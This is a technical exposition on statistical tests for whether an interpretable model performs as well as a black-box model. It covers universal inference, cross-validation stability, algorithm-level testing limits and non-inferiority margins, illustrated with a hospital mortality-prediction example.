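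A rejection then shows only that this trained network has a higher risk than the additive model, not that the training procedure is usually worse. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes the performance of a fitted model from that of the algorithm behind it, which is how well the algorithm learns from training sets of a given size. Held-out data make the fitted model easy to evaluate, but Luo and Barber prove that no test of the algorithm can do well with limited data unless it makes further assumptions. Assuming that the algorithm is stable removes this difficulty only if it is so stable that the fitted model hardly depends on the training sample.

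A hospital that finds its network performs worse than an additive model can reasonably decline to deploy that network. It would need different evidence to conclude that no network would outperform the additive model.

### Universal inference

The large-sample test relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor when there are few held-out cases or few disagreements. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) proposed a method that needs no such approximation. It was developed for hypotheses where the usual theory fails, such as those about the number of normal distributions in a mixture. The method fits a model on one part of the data. On the other part, it divides that model's likelihood by the highest likelihood of any model allowed by the null hypothesis, and rejects the null if the ratio exceeds 1/α.

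Dey, Martin and Williams (2024), in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*, replaced the likelihood with an arbitrary loss, so the method can also compare predictive models. Cecil and Mentch adapted it to model classes. With a single split, the statistic is

W = exp( ω (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_m) ),

where ω is a positive number called the *learning rate*. The analyst rejects if W exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a false rejection rate of 5%.

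The guarantee follows in three steps. Suppose that under the null hypothesis

E[exp(ωD)] ≤ 1

for a single held-out case. W is the product of m independent factors of this kind, so its expected value is at most 1 as well. *Markov's inequality* then limits how often W can be large. A variable that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 can exceed 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise those large values alone would push the mean above 1. In general, the probability that W exceeds 1/α is at most α. None of these steps requires m to be large.

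Dey and colleagues call the assumption about a single case the *strong central condition*. Let h* be the model with the lowest risk. The condition requires a positive number ω̄ such that, for every other model h under consideration and every ω from 0 up to ω̄,

E[ exp( ω (ℓ(h*, Z) − ℓ(h, Z)) ) ] ≤ 1.

Cecil and Mentch require something slightly weaker, that the inequality hold against every comparator the chosen fitting algorithm might return rather than every model in the comparator's class.

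The inequality holds automatically for Wasserman and colleagues because their loss is the negative log of the probability density that a model assigns to the observation. With ω = 1, exp(D) is the comparator's density divided by that of h*. If h* is the true distribution, averaging this ratio over the data distribution cancels the denominator and leaves the total probability under the comparator, which is at most 1. With other losses the denominator does not cancel, so the analyst has to justify the condition.

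Universal inference is easy to combine with the uniform route. Because the exponential function is increasing, the model in the class with the smallest W is the one with the lowest held-out loss. If W exceeds 20 for that model, it exceeds 20 for every model in the class. This shortcut doesn't work for the studentized statistic, because its denominator changes from model to model, so Cecil and Mentch combine that statistic with the selective route. Universal inference keeps its finite-sample guarantee only under the uniform route.

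### Why a tie breaks the condition

If two models have equal risk, D has a mean of zero. The exponential function curves upward, so by *Jensen's inequality*

E[exp(ωD)] ≥ exp(ω E[D]) = exp(0) = 1,

and the two sides are equal only if D never varies. If the models ever differ in their losses, the expected value is above 1 for every positive ω, and the strong central condition fails. With right-or-wrong losses on a yes-or-no outcome, any difference in predictions is enough. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), the work from which the condition comes, proves the corresponding general result: if a best model exists and the condition holds, all the best models have the same loss on practically every case.

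In a test of whether an interpretable model performs as well as a black box, an exact tie between two different models satisfies the null hypothesis, and it is the case in which false rejections are hardest to avoid. The Rashomon effect suggests that near ties between quite different models are common.

In the hospital's case, a simple formula shows how near ties limit the learning rate ω. Let p be the probability that only the additive model errs, and q the probability that only the network errs. The expected value of exp(ωD) is at most 1 exactly when ω ≤ ln(q/p). If q is 4% and p is 2%, the hospital can use a learning rate of up to 0.69. If q is 3.1% and p is 2.9%, the limit is 0.07, and the network would need to make at least 45 fewer errors than the additive model among the 1,000 patients before W exceeded 20. The large-sample test requires a lead of about 13. When p and q are equal,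 the limit is zero. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* gives a similar example, in which the largest usable rate shrinks to zero as two predictions approach equal risk.

Using too large a rate at a tie can make W exceed 20 by chance too often. Suppose p and q are both 3% and the hospital sets ω to 1. W then exceeds 20 whenever the network leads by three errors or more, which happens by chance about 37% of the time. With 100,000 patients it happens about 49% of the time, so collecting more data makes the problem worse.

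The condition can be easier to meet in regression if the class under test contains the true regression function. Suppose the comparator's prediction differs from the truth by δ and the noise is normal with variance σ². Under squared error, the comparator's expected disadvantage on that case is δ², and the variance of the difference in loss is 4σ²δ². Both are proportional to δ², so the condition holds for every ω up to 1/(2σ²), however small δ is. Two different models that are both wrong can have equal risk while the variance of their difference in loss stays large, and the condition then fails.

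A bounded loss and a convex parameter space are not enough to guarantee the condition, although Dey and colleagues state that they are and give right-or-wrong classification as an example. If the labels are coin tosses unrelated to a patient's blood pressure, every rule that predicts death below some blood-pressure threshold has an error rate of 50%. The thresholds form a convex set and the loss is bounded, but different thresholds give different predictions with equal risk, so the condition fails.

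*Fast rates in statistical and online learning* also defines a weaker condition, which allows the expected value to be as high as exp(ωε). An analyst can use it by subtracting the tolerance ε from every difference before exponentiating. (Cecil and Mentch instead subtract ε from the exponentiated total, where it is again not in units of loss.) If p and q are both 3% and the tolerance is one percentage point, any learning rate up to about 0.33 satisfies the weaker condition. But the same problem returns if the additive model is worse by exactly one percentage point, which the null hypothesis now permits.

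### A sufficient condition, and a conservative test

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for controlling false rejections. In the tied example with 1,000 patients, a learning rate of 0.1 gives W an expected value of about 1.35, so the proof no longer applies. Yet W exceeds 20 only if the network makes at least 30 fewer errors than the interpretable model, which happens less than 0.01% of the time in this example. In *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, Takatsu (2025) shows more generally that the confidence sets of Dey and colleagues can be valid in large samples without the strong central condition, given some regularity in the problem.

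The tiny error rate also shows a weakness of the method. Markov's inequality is exact only for unusual distributions, such as a W that is always either 0 or 20. For most others, the real false rejection rate is far below α, so the test loses power. Takatsu proves that for many standard problems the rate tends to zero as the sample size grows, and calls this *extreme conservativeness*. His remedy includes dividing by an estimated standard error and using the central limit theorem, which brings the method close to the large-sample test but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

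Wasserman and colleagues argue that their use of Markov's inequality is less loose than it looks, because they apply it to the exponential of a quantity with thin tails. In regular problems, their confidence sets shrink at the best possible rate as data accumulate, but they are larger than the classical ones. For the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions, the squared radius is about four times as large.

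For right-or-wrong losses, the exact coin-toss test already gives a finite-sample guarantee for two fitted models, and it remains valid at a tie. Universal inference is therefore more useful with other losses, or when the analyst wants to test every member of a searchable class. Cecil and Mentch mention concentration inequalities as another finite-sample option for bounded losses. These also hold at ties, but they can be very conservative. In the hospital example, the simplest of them, Hoeffding's inequality, would require a mean difference of 0.077, six times what the large-sample test requires.

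### Choosing the learning rate

With a fixed pair of models, both tests compare the same total, D₁ + … + D_m, with a threshold. In the hospital example, the large-sample test rejects if the total exceeds about 12.7. Universal inference rejects if it exceeds ln(20)/ω, or about 3.0/ω, where ω is the learning rate. The observed total is 12, so universal inference rejects with a learning rate of 0.3 but not with 0.2. An analyst who could choose ω after seeing the total could get either result.

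Dey and colleagues propose choosing the rate by resampling:

1. Find the model in the class with the lowest average loss on the full sample, and treat it as if it were the true best model.
2. Draw many new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement.
3. For each candidate rate, build a confidence set from each new sample and count how often the set contains the model from step 1.
4. Choose the rate for which this frequency is closest to 1 − α.

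They find that the procedure tends to choose smaller rates than necessary, which makes the test more cautious. It worked well in their simulations, but they have not proved that the guarantees hold when the same data determine the rate. It also requires a class in which the analyst can find the model with the lowest loss.

No single rate suits every problem, even among problems with the same loss. In simulations of quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome, Dey and colleagues found that the procedure chose higher rates for extreme percentiles than for central ones. The rates also rose as the relationship in the data became stronger.

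The five-step large-sample test assumes that the analyst fixed the number of held-out cases in advance. If a hospital instead checks the statistic every week and stops as soon as it passes 1.645, the false rejection rate will exceed 5%. When a suitable rate is available, the analyst can avoid this problem with Dey and colleagues' *online* version, which predicts each new case with a model fitted only to earlier cases and keeps a running product of the factors. Under the strong central condition, the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true, so the analyst may stop at any time. The online version requires a new fit after every case, which is feasible for a short regression but takes a lot of computation for a large network.

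### The two tests in a simulation

Cecil and Mentch compared the methods on a regression problem whose departure from linearity they could control. Each case has five features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

Y = 10γ sin(πX₁X₂) + 20γ(X₃ − 0.05)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise.

When γ is zero, the outcome is a linear function of two features plus noise, so the class of linear models contains the best predictor. As γ grows, the curved terms and the interaction between X₁ and X₂ contribute more to the outcome, and no linear model can represent them. The test compared linear models fitted by least squares with a random forest of 30 trees, using squared error as the loss.

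The simulation study used 1,000 runs for each setting, with total samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 cases, values of γ from 0 to 6 and a nominal false rejection rate of 5%. It included three tests: the studentized test with a single split into equal halves, its cross-validated version with ten parts, and universal inference applied to every linear model through the uniform route.

All three detected strong nonlinearity. At most positive values of γ, the cross-validated test had more power than universal inference.

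The way Cecil and Mentch chose the learning rate gave universal inference an advantage in the comparison. They generated many datasets from the true process with γ at zero and chose the largest rate, up to 1, that kept false rejections below 5%. A real analyst doesn't know the true process and would have to estimate the rate from the data by resampling, probably getting a lower rate and less power. Cecil and Mentch didn't do this because resampling was too slow to repeat across thousands of simulated datasets.

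The simulation also omits the case that causes the most trouble in theory, where a linear model is exactly tied with a different black box. When γ is zero, the best linear model is the true regression function, and a forest built from a finite sample predicts strictly worse. The null hypothesis therefore holds by a margin, and the simulation provides little information about how often either method would wrongly reject the linear model in an exact tie.

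In the feature-selection simulation, all the methods produced confidence sets of similar average size, though universal inference was available only for the linear models. Cross-validation therefore does not always have the advantage it had in the nonlinear problem. A plausible reason for that advantage is that a single split into halves trains each model on half of the data and measures its loss on the other half, while ten-fold cross-validation trains each model on 90% of the data and holds out every case once. But any two of the ten training sets share most of their cases, so the differences in loss are not independent, and the simple argument for the single-split test does not cover them.

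## Cross-validation and why near ties cause trouble

If a hospital splits its data on 1,000 patients into a training half and a test half, each model trains on only 500 patients, and a different random split could reverse the result. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten parts, or *folds*, of 100 patients each. The models train on nine folds (900 patients) and are tested on the remaining one, and this is repeated until each fold has been the test set once.

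In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured how much precision repeated splitting adds. On medical images and user reviews, 20 random splits gave a score as precise as a single split would give with a test set up to about 11 times as large. The gain depends on the algorithm. In a simulation, 200 splits were equivalent to a test set about 5 times as large for ridge regression, a stable linear method, and 15 times as large for a method whose fit varies more from one training set to the next.

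These gains apply to the score of a single algorithm. More splits also helped rank two algorithms correctly, but Eve and colleagues found that significance tests within one cross-validation run detected the same differences far less often. Adding splits did not change this at their sample sizes.

### What the ten folds estimate

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten additive models and ten networks. The average difference in loss estimates the additive models' average risk minus the networks' average risk. The hospital would normally refit its preferred method on all 1,000 patients and deploy that eleventh model instead. The eleventh model's risk is probably similar or slightly lower, but cross-validation has not measured it.

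The ten results are not independent, because any two training sets share 800 of their 900 patients. Each patient is tested in one fold and helps train the models for the other nine, so one unusual patient can shift the measured differences for all 900 patients tested in those nine folds.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives the variance of a cross-validated score from the two roles each case has, training and testing. Ten-fold cross-validation gives every case the same weight in both roles. Repeated random splits test some cases more often than others, which adds variance. To a first approximation, the variance does not depend on the number of folds, so the main benefit of ten folds over five is that each model trains on 90% of the data instead of 80%.

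O'Connell and Speiser cite a 2004 proof that no estimator of the variance of this kind of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. A test therefore needs an assumption about how strongly the folds influence one another.

### The stability condition

Cecil and Mentch (Theorem 2) give a condition under which the analyst can ignore the dependence. When it holds, the analyst can also apply the single-split test to the pooled differences from all ten folds, computing the standard error as if the cases were independent.

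To state the condition, let T be a training set of n cases and let D(T, z) be the difference in loss on case z when both models are trained on T. Subtracting the average difference on new cases gives

D̃(T, z) = D(T, z) − E[ D(T, Z) | T ].

The *loss stability* of the comparison is

γ = E[ ( D̃(T, Z) − D̃(T′, Z) )² ],

where T′ is the same training set with one case replaced by a new one. Despite the name, a smaller γ means a more stable comparison. The other ingredient is the variance of the difference between cases, after averaging over training sets:

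σ² = Var( E[ D(T, Z) | Z ] ).

Theorem 2 requires the ratio

r = nγ / σ²

to approach zero as the data grow. It also requires fewer folds than cases, and that a few very large differences do not dominate the average. The false rejection rate is then at most α in large samples. To extend the result to a whole model class by the selective route, the average risk of the ten fitted interpretable models must also be close to the lowest risk in their class.

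The factor n is there because each of the n training cases contributes a small effect. Half of nγ is an upper limit on how much the centered difference for a given patient varies with the whole training sample. If r is close to zero, the difference for a patient depends almost entirely on that patient and hardly at all on the training set, so the differences behave almost as if they were independent.

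Cecil and Mentch note that various algorithms, including nearest neighbors and ensembles, can satisfy a loss stability condition with suitable settings. But Theorem 2 requires the *difference* between two algorithms to be stable relative to its own variance, which does not follow from each algorithm being stable.

### How a stable method produces an unstable comparison

In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) prove that a comparison between two stable algorithms can be unstable. They call a comparison relatively stable if its *relative loss stability*, r, approaches zero.

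The problem comes from σ² in the denominator. Suppose the outcome is a true value f plus noise e. A model that predicts p has a squared error of (f − p + e)², which contains the term e². This noise remains however good the model is, so the variance of a single model's loss does not shrink to zero. But two models tested on the same patient have the same e², which cancels when the analyst subtracts one loss from the other. The difference then depends on how far apart the two predictions are. If both methods converge on the same predictions, σ² shrinks towards zero, and the comparison is relatively stable only if nγ shrinks faster.

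Bayle and colleagues study two closely related forms of linear regression. *Soft-thresholding* starts from the least-squares coefficients and moves each one towards zero by λ/n, stopping at zero if it gets there. The *Lasso* minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and this penalty also sets some of them to zero. In both methods, a larger λ gives smaller coefficients and usually a shorter model.

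The theorems assume that the data come from a linear model with independent normal features and normal noise, and that at least one true coefficient is zero. They compare two versions of the same method, whose penalties λ and λ + δ differ by a fixed amount, where λ grows no faster than √n. For soft-thresholding, the quantities behave as follows:

| | Loss stability γ | Variance σ² | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
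| One version by itself | about 1/n² | constant | about 1/n |
| Difference between two versions | at least about 1/n²·⁵ | about 1/n² | at least about √n |

The ratio for one version approaches zero, while the ratio for the comparison grows without limit. The Lasso behaves similarly. Each version is relatively stable by itself, but r for the comparison grows at least as fast as √n.

A rough calculation explains the rate in the table. When λ is about √n, the threshold λ/n is about 1/√n. If a coefficient's true value is zero, its least-squares estimate is also typically about 1/√n in size, so the estimate has a chance of roughly 1/√n of lying within 1/n of the threshold. When it lies that close, replacing one training case can push it across the threshold, and the gap between the two versions' coefficients then jumps from zero to as much as δ/n. Multiplying the squared jump, about 1/n², by its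 probability, about 1/√n, gives a γ of about 1/n²·⁵.

If the true coefficient is not zero, its estimate eventually stays well away from the threshold. Each version then shrinks it by its full amount, so the gap is δ/n whichever cases are in the training set.

### The simulations

Bayle and colleagues checked the theory on data with ten features. Four of the true coefficients were 3, 1, −5 and 3, and the other six were zero. The noise had a standard deviation of 10. They used ten folds and total sample sizes of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and repeated the cross-validation 50,000 times for each size. The penalties were √n and √n + 1.

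For one version by itself, the standardized errors of the cross-validation estimate followed the normal distribution that the theory predicts. For the comparison, their distribution was still bell-shaped but too wide. The usual variance estimate was too small, so confidence intervals contained the true difference much less often than their stated level. More data did not help; the ratio r grew roughly as √n, about 32-fold from the smallest sample to the largest. The Lasso had the same problem when λ was chosen by an inner cross-validation, as it normally would be in practice.

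The differences were tiny. With 900 training cases, the paper's formulas give a standard deviation across cases of about 141 for a single model's loss and about 0.04 for the difference in loss between the two versions. Few analysts would care which version is better. Subtracting a tolerance of any practical size from the mean difference would prevent false rejections here, because the estimate is very accurate in absolute terms. A test without a tolerance lacks this protection, and Cecil and Mentch set theirs close to zero in their experiments.

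Other comparisons stay stable. In simulations with two versions of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients smoothly without setting them to zero, γ fell as 1/n⁴ and σ² as 1/n², so r approached zero. The comparison with soft-thresholding was also stable when none of the ten true coefficients was zero, but a single zero is enough to make it unstable.

Bayle and colleagues show that an analyst cannot assume a comparison is relatively stable just because each method is. They make claims only about the algorithms they studied, and they do not claim that cross-validation fails for every comparison. They also leave open whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid.

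### Two kinds of near tie

They compared two versions of one method. The same mechanism could affect a comparison between an additive model and a neural network, although nobody has proved that it does. Suppose both models' predictions approach each patient's true risk of death as the data grow. The additive model then performs as well as the network, so the null hypothesis is true, but the two models' predictions also converge, so σ² shrinks towards zero. Advocates of interpretable models hope for this outcome, yet it is where the condition behind the cross-validated test is least likely to hold. A false rejection would wrongly persuade the hospital that it must give up accuracy to get a readable model.

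Two models can also have equal risk while making different errors, in which case σ² stays above zero and γ only has to shrink faster than 1/n. Universal inference has the opposite weakness, since its condition fails when tied models predict differently but can hold when both approach the true regression function. An analyst can check how much the two models' predictions differ to see which kind of tie is more likely.

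Checking relative stability is harder. Bayle and colleagues estimated r from up to five million draws simulated from a known distribution, but a hospital does not know the distribution of its data. Luo and Barber cite an earlier proof that an algorithm's stability is hard to establish by experiment if its theoretical properties are unknown.

### Two remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to go back to a single split, where the held-out differences are independent and the test needs no stability condition. But splitting 1,000 patients in half makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as it would be if all 1,000 were test cases. It also leaves 500 patients for training instead of 900, so the fitted interpretable model is less likely to be close to the best in its class.

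Bayle and colleagues offer a second remedy that keeps cross-validation, in their Proposition 6.1. The analyst computes a separate confidence interval for each method's risk, [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂], each at level 1 − α/2. The interval for the difference is

[ L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂ ].

Each separate interval misses its target with probability at most α/2 in large samples, so the chance that either misses is at most α. If both contain their targets, the combined interval contains the difference. The method requires only a valid interval for each algorithm, which cross-validation provides if each algorithm is relatively stable by itself.

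The interval from Proposition 6.1 is much wider than a paired interval because it ignores the errors that the two models share. Suppose that the additive model errs on 11.2% of 1,000 test cases and the network on 10.0%, with the same disagreements as in the earlier hospital example. A paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The interval from Proposition 6.1 runs from about −3.2 to 5.6 points, nearly three times as wide. The difference in width grows as the models' predictions converge, and in the soft-thresholding simulation the safe interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the invalid one. It remains an open question whether a tighter interval is possible when each algorithm is known only to be stable by itself.

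### Judging a model or judging an algorithm

Both remedies concern models that the analyst has fitted. Luo and Barber ask whether data can also show that one *algorithm* is better than another, meaning it has lower expected risk over training sets of size n. They consider tests in which the analyst may run the algorithms any number of times on real, resampled or simulated data, but may not use theoretical knowledge of how the algorithms work. Each test must keep its false rejection rate at or below α for every pair of algorithms and every data distribution.

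Let N be the number of available cases and Δ the true advantage of the better algorithm. Let Δ_max be the largest difference in risk between any two models on this task, and suppose that the loss difference for one case lies between −B and B. Their Theorem 5 proves that

power ≤ α × ( 1 + (Δ + c) / (Δ_max − c) )^(N/n), where c = B(1/α − 1)/N,

whenever the data or prediction problem allows infinitely many different cases and Δ_max exceeds c. The power also cannot exceed 1. With a large N, the correction c is negligible. Since Δ cannot exceed Δ_max, the bound is then at most about α × 2^(N/n).

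If a hospital with 10,000 patients uses ten-fold cross-validation, each training set has 9,000 patients, so N/n is about 1.11. Suppose that α is 5%, the losses are right-or-wrong, and the inputs fully determine the outcome, so that Δ_max is 1. If one algorithm's expected error is one percentage point lower than the other's, no such test can detect the difference with a probability above about 5.1%, barely more than the 5% from rejecting at random. Even for the largest possible advantage, the limit is about 11%. For the limit to allow 80% power at a one-point difference, the hospital would need about 2.5 million patients, or 280 times the size of one training set. By contrast, with 10,000 held-out patients, the coin-toss test had a 93% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two *fitted* models.

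A dataset of 10,000 patients contains only one independent training set of 9,000. An algorithm may do well when trained on that set but badly when trained on most others, and overlapping training sets cannot rule this out without assumptions. Luo and Barber show that, for judging a single algorithm whose predictions are scored as right or wrong, a simple test has close to the best possible power. The test consists of dividing the data into separate batches, training the algorithm on all but one case in each batch, and testing it on the remaining case.

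By Theorems 6 and 7, the same bound applies even if the analyst knows that removing one training case changes the loss, or the comparison, only slightly. The bound stops applying when the average change is much smaller than 1/n. In that case, evaluating the fitted model is as good as evaluating the algorithm.

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* gives the corresponding large-sample result. If changing one training case barely changes the risk of the fitted model, cross-validation estimates the risk of the fitted models and the risk of the algorithm with equal precision. Otherwise, the estimate for the algorithm has an extra source of variance, and it is unclear how to estimate that variance without additional cases. The monograph suggests setting aside √n cases to estimate it (for example, 100 out of 10,000), which works under further stability conditions.

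A hospital about to deploy a particular model needs to know how that model performs. Luo and Barber likewise suggest that an analyst who plans to deploy a model may care more about the fitted models, while a researcher proposing a new method may care more about the algorithms. If the hospital deploys the models it tested, it can estimate their performance directly from a single split. If it refits them on all the data, it has to assume that the new versions are at least about as good. A hospital that plans to retrain its model every month also needs to know how well the algorithm performs, and one dataset provides little evidence on that without further assumptions.

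### Random seeds

With deep networks, the result of training also depends on the *random seed*, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training cases. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variance of a score into parts due to the seed and to the test cases. A larger test set reduces only the second part. If a network's error rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a single run estimates the training procedure's average error with a standard error of at least 0.5 points, even with a million test cases. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.16 points.

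Published comparisons often use far fewer runs than they need. Knopov and Shvai reexamined a comparison of two training methods for a network that detects unfamiliar images. The comparison used two runs per method, and the methods' average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Given the variation between runs, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods differ by less than 0.01. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would require 12 runs per method.

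Retraining with new seeds is not a substitute for drawing new splits. Eve and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds on one fixed split does not reduce the error that comes from which cases happen to be in the test set.

Their experiment with two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, also shows that the algorithm that is better on average may not produce the better model in a typical run. They trained both on 3,000 reviews to predict star ratings. XLM-RoBERTa did better on most single splits, but it occasionally failed to learn, and those failures pulled its average slightly below BERT's. A comparison on a single split correctly put BERT ahead in only 24% of runs, compared with 56% for 20 splits.

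A deployer who can recognize and discard a failed run might reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa. Once a network is trained, its seed is fixed, so the deployer can compare it with an additive model on a single split without accounting for other seeds.

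## Failing to find a difference and showing there is none

On 1,000 held-out patients, the additive model in the earlier example had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the network's, and the test did not reject the hypothesis that the additive model is at least as good. A hospital that prefers the readable additive model can cite this result as evidence that the two perform equally well only to the extent that the test would have detected a difference large enough to matter.

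### What a non-rejection rules out

The test rejects when the observed difference exceeds about 1.3 points. If the models disagree on 6% of patients, the chance of that depends on the true difference as follows:

| True extra error of the additive model | Chance that the test rejects |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% |
| 2 points | 83% |
| 3 points | 99% |

A non-rejection is therefore strong evidence against a gap of 3 points and very weak evidence against a gap of 1 point.

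These probabilities describe the test before anyone has seen the data. Once the results are in, a confidence limit is more informative, because it also takes account of the observed difference. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the additive model's extra error is

0.012 + 1.645 × 0.0077 = 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. If the additive model had made only two more errors than the network instead of 12, the test would also not have rejected, but the upper limit would have been about 1.5 points. The two non-rejections look the same in a report that gives only the decision.

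Noise in the data can make a test reject less often even when the gap between the best models of each class stays the same. Cecil and Mentch took four real datasets on which their cross-validated test had rejected linear models in a comparison with random forests, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the outcomes. With enough noise, the test rejected much less often, which they interpret as support for the view that simple models catch up with complex ones when data are noisy. But on the three regression datasets the loss was squared error, and independent noise adds the same amount to the expected squared error of any two fixed models. The gap between the best linear model and the best forest therefore did not change. The noise made the differences in loss more variable, and probably made the fitted forests worse, so the test detected the gap less often.

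### Reversing the null hypothesis

An analyst who wants positive evidence for the interpretable model can make its inferiority the null hypothesis. Let Δ = R(h) − R(g) be the extra risk of the interpretable model h over the comparator g, and let δ be the margin, the largest extra risk that would still be unimportant. A *non-inferiority test* has the hypotheses

H₀: Δ ≥ δ against H₁: Δ < δ.

With D̄ for the mean difference in loss on the held-out cases and SE for its standard error, the analyst rejects H₀ at the 5% level if

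(D̄ − δ) / SE < −1.645, which is the same as D̄ + 1.645 × SE < δ.

The second form compares the upper confidence limit with the margin. The hospital's limit of 2.5 points is below a margin of 3 points, so the additive model passes (p = 0.01). With the same data, it fails at a margin of 1 point (p = 0.60).

In Cecil and Mentch's test, the interpretable class stays in the confidence set until there is enough evidence to remove it, so a small sample favors it. A non-inferiority test reverses the hypotheses, so a small sample counts against the interpretable model. The 5% limit then applies to the chance of accepting a model that is worse by the margin or more.

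An *equivalence test* also rules out a large difference in the other direction:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against H₁: |Δ| < δ.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, with null hypotheses Δ ≥ δ and Δ ≤ −δ. The analyst claims equivalence only if both are rejected. Knopov and Shvai prove for their version that this happens exactly when the two-sided 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval can be 90% instead of 95% because only one of the null hypotheses can be true, and a false claim of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting that one at the 5% level.

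A hospital choosing between a readable model and a black box usually needs only non-inferiority, since it would not mind if the readable model were better. Drug regulators test non-inferiority at a stricter level of 2.5%, which means checking that the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is below the margin. For the hospital, the upper end is 2.7 points, which is still within a 3-point margin.

A difference test and a non-inferiority test can give any combination of results. The following invented examples use a margin of 2 points and models that disagree on 6% of patients:

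| Held-out patients | Extra error of the additive model | 90% interval | Shown to be worse? | Shown to be non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | −1.1 to 1.5 | no | yes |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | −0.1 to 2.5 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.7 to 4.3 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 0.8 to 1.6 | yes | yes |

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, use the label "no difference detected" for results like the second row and never treat them as equivalence. In the last row, the additive model is almost certainly worse than the network, but by less than the hospital cares about. In the third, it is worse, but the data leave open whether the difference exceeds the margin. (If some patients contribute several records, the standard error has to allow for that, as in the non-inferiority test in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026).)

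### How many held-out cases are enough

An analyst can work out the required number of held-out cases before collecting them. Suppose that the two models are truly equal. The observed difference then varies around zero with standard deviation SE, and the interpretable model passes if this difference is below δ − 1.645 × SE. A normal variable with mean zero falls below 0.842 standard deviations 80% of the time. For 80% power, the analyst therefore needs

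δ − 1.645 × SE = 0.842 × SE.

The standard error is √(v/m), where v is the variance of the difference in loss for one case and m is the number of held-out cases. Solving for m gives

m = v × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ².

When each prediction is scored as right or wrong and the two models are equally accurate, v is the share of cases on which exactly one model is right. With v = 0.06, the hospital needs about 410 patients for a margin of 3 points and about 3,700 for 1 point. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a margin of half a point requires about 14,800.

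With its 1,000 patients, the hospital had only a 36% chance of passing a 1-point margin even if the models were equal. It had no chance of showing equivalence within 1 point, because the 90% interval extends about 1.3 points on either side of the estimate and is too wide to fit inside the margin. The comparison of two training methods that Knopov and Shvai reexamined had a similar problem. By their approximate formula, two runs of each method were too few to establish equivalence, whatever the observed difference.

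The required number also depends on several assumptions:

- If the models disagree on 20% of cases instead of 6%, a 1-point margin requires about 12,400 cases. Pairs of models that make nearly the same predictions are much cheaper to compare.
- If the interpretable model is truly half a point worse, only half a point of the 1-point margin remains, and the hospital needs about 14,800 cases instead of 3,700. If it is truly half a point better, about 1,650 are enough.
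- At the regulators' 2.5% level, the figure for a 1-point margin rises from 3,700 to about 4,700. An equivalence test at the 5% level needs about 5,100.

The hospital can estimate the rate of disagreement from its tuning data, without using the held-out cases. The Singapore comparison had 24,974 held-out admissions, which would be enough for a margin of about 0.4 points if two classifiers disagreed on 6% of them. A hospital with only a few thousand patients has a harder choice, because every case it holds out for a precise comparison is one it can't use for training.

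### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect the harm that extra errors would do. At a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, a margin of 1 point allows up to 200 more wrong predictions annually. How much harm they do depends on how staff use the predictions. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers for gastrointestinal disease, uses a margin of 3 points because an endoscopist reviews every output. The same margin would be hard to defend for a system that acts without human review. If failing to predict a death does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the hospital should give it ten times the weight in the loss and state the margin in units of that loss.

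Drug regulators have long experience with this problem. When an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical, a company may try to show that its new drug is not much worse than the existing one. The US FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. The first, M₁, is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with placebo, so a new drug that is worse by that much may have no effect. The second, M₂, is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M₁.

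The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the existing drug streptokinase had lowered mortality by an estimated 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. The FDA took 2.1 points as M₁ and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. A trial ruled out a mortality increase that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

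A prediction model can be compared in the same way with a rule that uses no information about the patient. Suppose that 12% of the hospital's patients die. A rule that predicts survival for everyone then has an error rate of 12%, only 2 points above the network's 10%. With a margin of 3 points, this rule would count as non-inferior to the network, so the additive model's success at that margin would show very little. By the FDA's reasoning, the margin has to be below 2 points, and keeping half of the network's benefit would require a margin of 1 point, which the additive model does not meet.

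Keeping a fixed fraction of the benefit does not sufficiently justify a margin either. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) notes that if the existing drug has a large effect, losing a large part of it may still be unacceptable. If a network lowers the error rate from 40% to 10%, a rule that keeps half the benefit would allow a 15-point margin, and few hospitals would want a model that much worse.

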